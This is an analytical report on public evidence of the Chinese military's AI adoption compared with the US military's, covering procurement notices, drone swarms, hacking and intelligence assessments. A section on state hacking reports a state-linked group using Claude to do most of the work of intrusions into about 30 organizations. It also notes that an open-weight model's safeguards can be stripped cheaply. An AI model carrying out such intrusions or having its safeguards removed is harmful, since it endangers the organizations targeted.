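The committees make a more serious allegation about Z.ai, which is already on a US trade blacklist. They report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The bureau's work is thought to include cyber espionage and intercepting communications. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the bureau and Z.ai. In US intelligence reports, that phrase usually means the information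 is plausible and credibly sourced but not sufficiently corroborated.

The public annex on Z.ai is less than a page long, and the committees don't say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have been customers asking about software, officials inspecting the company or officers planning joint work. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may have stronger evidence that they can't publish.

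IANS's story includes no response from Beijing or the Chinese developers. When Reuters asked about military use of AI a year earlier, the Chinese defense ministry, DeepSeek and the state-owned arms maker Norinco did not reply, and Huawei declined to comment on military use of its chips, according to The Jerusalem Post. Their silence is weak evidence either way. A denial from DeepSeek would also be weak evidence, because a company that publishes its model weights can't see who runs them.

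On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies (Holland & Knight (2026)). The listing reflects the Pentagon's judgment about the companies, but it doesn't show which AI systems the PLA runs.

### One notice on the evidence ladder

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick quote a notice that a military unit in Anhui province published in March 2025. The unit wanted a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System", a cyber range that could work with "DeepSeek and other large models". Its required functions included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

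| Level | Public evidence | What would count as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The unit's own request | The request is enough |
| Bought | McFaul and Bresnick mention no contract | An award notice naming the supplier and price |
| Installed | None | A record that the unit accepted the system, or a later request to maintain or upgrade it |
| In routine use | None | Training schedules, or papers by staff who used the range |
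| Shown to have an effect | None | Trainees who do better than similar trainees on an ordinary range |

The request reached only the first level. DeepSeek had released R1 just two months earlier, so the unit quickly took an interest in commercial language models. The phrase "and other large models" suggests that the unit did not want to depend on a single developer.

The purpose is less clear than the term "intelligent attack" suggests. Ranges are for practice, so the AI might play the attacker while trainees defend a network, or it might help trainees attack. CSET's *Downrange* explains that offensive teams also rehearse on ranges, which can copy a specific target such as an electrical substation. The published wording fits all of these uses.

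The House committees' notice of 10 July contains the same two phrases. It could be a second attempt to buy the Anhui system, which would mean the first request had not produced one. Another unit could also have copied the wording, which would mean interest has spread. A researcher who counts notices without determining which is true could count one project twice.

### American models and chips in Chinese military research

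A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers have used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems (Baptista, 2026). The Jamestown Foundation supplied some of the material, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), a summary of the same findings.

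This technique, called distillation, here produces small, specialized models that can run locally without a large data center. That suits an army that wants AI on closed networks.

The papers are good evidence that researchers have tried this, because researchers have little reason to invent a dependence on American technology. But they are poor evidence that fighting units use it, since a researcher can publish a successful experiment that no unit adopts, and a patent application doesn't prove that the invention works. The figure of 80 also has no baseline, because nobody has counted how many similar papers used only Chinese models.

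Patents had provided similar evidence a year earlier. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence, Recorded Future judged it very likely that the PLA and its suppliers had built tools on models from Meta and OpenAI as well as on Chinese ones. It also expected them to favor models adapted for intelligence work, because general-purpose models have limitations in that work.

The PLA also asks for American chips. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested 16 Nvidia H100s for research that used DeepSeek and Qwen models, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Sixteen chips are enough to run and adapt existing models but far too few to build a frontier model. McFaul and Bresnick have seen hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware since 2023.

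Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. The requests show that some units want them anyway, but not how many got them. Costello (2026), working for the data company WireScreen, reviewed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and concluded that export controls had caused shortages but not cut off the supply. Other notices require Chinese technology. The Jamestown Foundation's Sunny Cheung sees a shift toward Chinese chips, though Reuters could not independently confirm it (Taipei Times (2025)).

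### Drones and vehicles shown in public

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed a range of unmanned systems, though a parade can't show how autonomous they are. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* connects the display with the PLA's requests for unmanned combat vehicles and drone swarms.

In a true swarm, the drones share information and divide the work among themselves. If one drone finds a target and another runs low on power, the rest adjust without a person redirecting each one. Drones flying together along programmed routes may look the same but can't adapt like this.

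CSET found a PLA request for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. For 80 aircraft, a single control station would need only 80 links, but jamming the station would disable the whole group. If every aircraft could instead communicate directly with every other, the group would survive the loss of the station but would have 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 possible links to manage. The PLA's planners seem to be working on this problem, since its other requests include networks for passing data within swarms and ways to resist jamming. No public test shows that the PLA can meet the 80-aircraft specification.

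Language models have entered this area as well. McFaul and Bresnick describe a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Norinco has shown an autonomous support vehicle that it says is powered by DeepSeek, according to Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations*. The model's role is unclear from this description. It might turn a spoken order into a route while older software drives, or it might be there mainly for publicity. A working demonstration is stronger evidence than a brochure, but Norinco wants to sell the vehicle and has not shown that PLA units use it.

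Decision-support software is harder to observe publicly than a vehicle. The Jamestown Foundation reports that pilot programs for some systems using DeepSeek and other models are already under way. A pilot program goes further than a request, but it can end without the PLA adopting anything.

### AI in Chinese state hacking

The clearest documented case involved an American model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made the main decisions. Claude's output also contained errors, such as supposedly obtained login details that did not work.

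Anthropic could see what the group did with Claude, so its account of the model's role is fairly reliable. The group's link to the Chinese state is harder for outsiders to check, and Beijing regularly denies sponsoring hackers. Anthropic did not identify the group as part of the PLA, and other arms of the Chinese state also carry out espionage, so the case is evidence about state hacking in general rather than the military in particular.

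Much of the better-known Chinese hacking reveals little about China's use of AI. CSET cites the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon campaigns, which reached American telecommunications networks and possibly other critical infrastructure, as evidence of advanced skill, but it does not claim that they involved AI. Skilled hackers carried out such operations long before language models could help.

Chinese models can also already help meaningfully with offensive cyber operations, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. British tests have since found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs at the level of a recent American model. The House committees add that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model costs only a few thousand dollars in compute. These findings concern what the models can do, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

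The use of a Chinese model in a cyberattack doesn't show who carried it out either. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the committees describe a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Almost anyone could have carried out the attack, since both the tool and the model are free to download.

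American models probably play a smaller role than the known cases suggest. Anthropic runs Claude on computers it can monitor, so it can catch hackers who misuse the model. If a PLA unit runs DeepSeek on a closed network, the developer has no record of how the model is used, and outsiders would have to find traces of the AI on the victim's computers.

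## Comparing the two militaries when key facts are secret

Public sources contain much more evidence of daily AI use by the US military than by the PLA. The gap reflects both a real difference in use and how much each country reveals, and outsiders can't separate the two. Official US assessments help only a little, because they cover the PLA's use of AI briefly and the most detailed ones describe 2024.

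### A count of systems also measures openness

Congress approves the Pentagon's budget, GAO audits its programs, courts make officials explain their decisions, and reporters sue for its contracts. The PLA faces no comparable public scrutiny. Beijing doesn't announce what it spends on military procurement or research, according to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the PLA, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The Pentagon estimates that China spent $304 billion to $377 billion on defense in 2024, or 32% to 63% more than the $231 billion it announced.

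That range is $73 billion wide, about 200 times the yearly value of the PLA's public AI contracts. A secret AI program many times larger than the public one could fit within it. Estimates of narrower categories are just as uncertain. A Washington consultancy now thinks China spends more on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, although the Pentagon ranks China second in total military spending.

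Suppose each military uses 50 AI systems every day, and outsiders learn of 30 American ones and five Chinese ones. They would count six times as many American systems, even though both militaries use the same number. If China used 150 systems and outsiders still learned of only a tenth of them, they would count 15. The American military would then appear to use twice as many systems as China's, when it actually used a third as many. Correcting the count requires knowing what share of each country's systems becomes public, which nobody outside the two governments knows.

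### Why both sides exaggerate and conceal

American officials can gain from exaggerating both their own military's AI and the PLA's. Overstating American AI may deter China and please the companies that supply it, while overstating the PLA's helps to justify a larger budget. Officials also have good reason to keep details secret, because an enemy who knows what confuses an image-recognition system can disguise its vehicles accordingly, and a detailed statement about a Chinese system may reveal how American spies learned of it.

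China also has reasons to overstate its military abilities, since it wants to frighten opponents and its arms makers want foreign customers. During exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024, official Chinese accounts and fake accounts posing as Taiwanese citizens exaggerated what the PLA could do, according to the Department of War. But China has reasons for secrecy too, because a Chinese AI company that admits to military work risks American sanctions, and the PLA would lose the advantage of surprise if it described its best systems.

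Some of the exaggeration takes place inside the PLA. In March 2024 He Weidong, then one of its most senior generals, complained of poor equipment and of false reports to the Central Military Commission. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study of the PLA's weaknesses, gives falsified training certificates, maintenance books and proficiency reports as examples of how corruption could weaken it in a war. Readiness figures stolen from the PLA would therefore include false ones, and China's leaders may not know how well their AI systems work either.

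### The missile gap

American analysts have badly misjudged a secretive rival before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Over the next few years many American politicians, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor.

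| Date | US intelligence estimate of Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity to have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The Soviet Union seems to have had about four ICBM launch pads in 1961. The United States had several dozen ICBMs by then, so the missile gap was in America's favor.

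Satellite photographs made it possible to correct the estimate. The first successful American mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. The first Soviet ICBMs needed large launch sites served by railways, which were hard to hide from overhead cameras.

The high figures described how many missiles Soviet factories could build, but many people took them as a forecast of how many they would build. The first missile was huge and slow to fuel, so Soviet leaders deployed very few and waited for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The U-2 flights had found no large missile force, but this reassured few people because the flights had covered only part of the country. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than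 the Army and Navy did.

Any PLA unit with suitable computers can download DeepSeek's models, but that doesn't mean it has deployed them.

The comparison doesn't hold for how the mistake came to light, because satellites can't count software. Epoch AI could estimate the number of chips at Horinger from pictures of its cooling units, but such pictures don't show what the computers are running, and a useful model can fit on a single server. A factory takes months to build another missile, whereas a technician can copy a model onto a thousand computers in a day. Even an exact count of those copies wouldn't show whether officers trusted them.

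AI is easier to assess than Soviet missiles were in one respect, because American testers can download the same open-weight models that PLA units ask for and measure what they can do. How the PLA adapts and uses those models is secret.

Estimates of a rival can also be too low, so the missile gap is a poor reason to assume that they are usually too high. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stock of nuclear warheads, then in the low 200s, to double within a decade. By 2024 the stock had roughly tripled.

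### What the official assessments say about AI

In its March 2026 annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI. The agencies write that China aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030, which is close to a goal Beijing published in 2017. They add that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, but name no Chinese system. In the section on AI, they make no finding about the PLA and don't state how confident they are in their judgments.

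The agencies were more specific a year earlier, when they thought the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people online and help attack computer networks, as reported in Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*. The 2026 section omits that judgment, but the agencies may have left it out for reasons other than a change in the PLA's plans. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the new assessment understates cyber risks and China's strategy toward Taiwan.

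Both years' assessments describe the PLA's progress on the forces it would need to seize Taiwan as "steady but uneven". In 2026 the agencies say the PLA is "probably" making this progress. American intelligence standards define "probably" as a roughly 55% to 80% chance, so the agencies allow at least a one-in-five chance that they are wrong. This probability is separate from a confidence level, which describes the quality of the evidence.

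At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, Chinese companies displayed truck-mounted drone launchers and a model of a two-seat fighter meant to control other aircraft. The US Department of War considered the AI features on show either "aspirational" claims about the future or "modest" abilities for narrow tasks. The unmanned systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, steer them by remote control or give them extensive instructions.

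The department states this without a "probably", but its evidence is what companies chose to advertise, which reveals little about secret systems. It is more cautious about hacking, saying that commercial AI "probably will benefit" the PLA. The department also wrote that Chinese progress on language models in 2024 had narrowed the gap with American ones, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). It listed possible military uses such as writing code for cyber operations and answering officers' questions. Most of these judgments predate DeepSeek-R1.

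In December 2026, by contrast, Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told a defense conference that over the past year the PLA had added AI to its battle networks "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). These networks combine data from satellites, ships and aircraft so that Chinese forces can find and strike distant targets. The claim is worth taking seriously because Rounds receives classified briefings, but a defense conference is also a natural place to argue for more spending. His remark and the Pentagon's could both be accurate, since they describe different years and probably different systems.

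### Chinese fears for the nuclear missiles

Chinese military researchers worry about American AI too. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Chris Buckley's New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and destroy China's missiles before China could fire them. China's deterrent depends on enough of its missiles surviving a first strike to hit back. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States has around 1,800 deployed.

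A modest improvement in American tracking could matter a great deal. Suppose China has 100 mobile launchers and the United States can find and destroy each one with a probability of 90%. On average 10 would survive, and the chance of destroying all of them would be 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. If AI raised the probability to 98%, only two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be 0.98^100, or about 13%. These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If one breakthrough in tracking exposed them all at once, the danger to China would be greater.

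Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the American decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A launcher driving at 40 kilometers per hour would then cover one kilometer or less during the decision, instead of 10 to 20. But it would cover another 20 kilometers during a half-hour missile flight, so a faster decision would be of limited use unless American forces could also track the launcher continuously or strike from much closer.

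The studies show that some Chinese specialists take American AI seriously, but not that the United States can find the missiles. The researchers can't test secret American systems and may be relying partly on claims by American officials and companies that want to impress. A frightening assessment can also help a researcher win funding for countermeasures. China is testing AI that would help its own missiles evade defenses.

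Fear of AI also cannot explain all of China's nuclear buildup. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that the size and shape of the force have followed Chinese leaders' views of their main adversary since the 1960s. The arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, which was well before ChatGPT's release.

The fear could be dangerous even if it is mistaken. China is working toward being able to fire its missiles on warning of an attack, before incoming missiles land. China's satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes, according to the Department of War. Leaders who doubt that their missiles would survive an attack have more reason to rely on such a warning, which could be false.

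### Does a better model make a stronger military?

The best public American models are probably three to five months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The PLA can use China's open-weight models without asking anyone, and so can the Pentagon. Part of the American lead also leaks, since Chinese military researchers have trained systems on the outputs of American models, as Baptista reported. The lead that matters in a war is between the models that each side has actually installed:

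lead in installed models = lead in released models + Chinese installation delay − American installation delay

If the United States were four months ahead in released models but took eight months to install one on a secret network, while the PLA took three, the PLA would be using models one month more advanced. These installation times are hypothetical, and the PLA's real one is unknown. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, and its dispute with Anthropic still keeps it from using the highest-scoring public model, Claude Fable 5.2. Approval for one network also doesn't cover another. For example, the approval announced in December 2025 for xAI's models to join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, was for sensitive but unclassified information.

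For many military tasks, data matters more than a model's general ability. Software that recognizes vehicles has to learn what they look like when camouflaged, damaged or half hidden. American forces have collected such data in their own operations, most recently in Iran. The PLA has to learn largely from other countries' wars, and *Watching Beijing Watching Moscow* (Cheung, 2026) describes how closely Chinese analysts study Russia's war in Ukraine. ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that the PLA's earlier investments in AI-enabled swarms and large reconnaissance drones are probably skewing the conclusions it draws from that war. Data from Ukraine also goes out of date quickly, because each side develops new countermeasures within weeks.

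China's clearest advantage is in making drones. US intelligence agencies expect Beijing to keep trying to maintain American dependence on Chinese drones. Chinese restrictions on parts have already weakened Ukraine's negotiating position, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*. Having more drones can matter more than having better software. If 10,000 drones hit their targets 30% of the time, they score 3,000 hits, while 100,000 drones with a success rate of only 10% score 10,000. The PLA seems to plan on using many drones. It relied heavily on them in simulated Taiwan operations, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*.

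The United States has far more combat experience than China. China has not fought a major war since its border conflict with Vietnam nearly 50 years ago, and it performed relatively poorly in that war, as Ma (2026) noted in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*. Jones and colleagues think that the PLA could struggle with "dynamic targeting", which means finding and striking targets that planners did not pick in advance. The United States uses Maven for this, among other jobs, so AI might help the PLA a lot here. But part of the problem is organizational, and a better model can't make separate headquarters share their data. A Pentagon report discussed by War on the Rocks found that the PLA's services would have trouble coordinating strikes and damage assessments quickly enough.

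The PLA's command culture could also limit the benefits of good software. Its units have both a military commander and a political commissar, and Jones and colleagues expect this arrangement to slow decisions and discourage initiative in wartime. If so, faster planning software would save little time. Fabricated logistics records are another problem, because software that uses them to forecast shortages will make bad forecasts.

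Jones and colleagues set out to examine the PLA's weaknesses, so their study emphasizes them, but they acknowledge that the PLA has improved in almost every area. Specialists disagree about how much the weaknesses matter. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a debate in which the most skeptical believe that the PLA can't overcome its cultural and organizational problems, or that its overriding purpose is to keep the Communist Party in power.

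A few months' lead in models probably makes little difference to most of this work. Hacking is the most likely exception, because the model can do much of the job itself and being first matters.

### Five military functions on the evidence ladder

The table gives the highest level that public evidence supports, with confidence in brackets. High confidence means several kinds of records agree. Medium means one good source or several partial ones, and low means the evidence is old, indirect or likely to miss the most important systems. The drone row covers only drones that can find targets or coordinate with each other with little human help.

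| Function | United States | China | Fact that would change the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis and targeting | In routine use (high) | Bought (low) | PLA training or maintenance records that show daily use |
| Command advice | Installed (medium) | Installed for trials (low) | Exercise records showing how often commanders on either side use the advice |
| Autonomous drones | Bought (medium) | Announced (low) | An independent test in which either side's swarm finds targets despite jamming |
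| Cyber operations | Announced (low) | Used in real operations by state-linked hackers (medium) | A documented American operation that used AI, or proof that a PLA unit ran a Chinese one |
| Logistics | In routine use for some equipment (high) | Bought (low) | A Chinese audit of which units use their forecasting software |

The first row shows the largest well-supported gap. Maven has more than 100,000 users, while the evidence for China is mainly requests and contracts. If Rounds is right about the PLA's battle networks, China belongs at least one level higher, but the public record doesn't yet contain enough detail to justify moving it.

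The gap in the drone row is much less certain. Under its Replicator program, the Pentagon signed contracts in 2024 for software that lets drones work in teams. China's low placing is based mostly on public requests and on the Pentagon's account of what companies displayed that year. PLA units may have bought or installed better systems since.

In cyber operations, unlike most other areas, more is publicly known about China's activity than about that of the United States. American companies and agencies publish what they learn about Chinese hackers. The Department of War reports that hackers linked to the Chinese state had already used AI by 2024 to study networks, deceive people and refine their commands. The US military rarely describes its own hacking, and China publishes less about the attacks it suffers. China therefore ranks higher in this row, although the United States has the better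 models and may well use them more.
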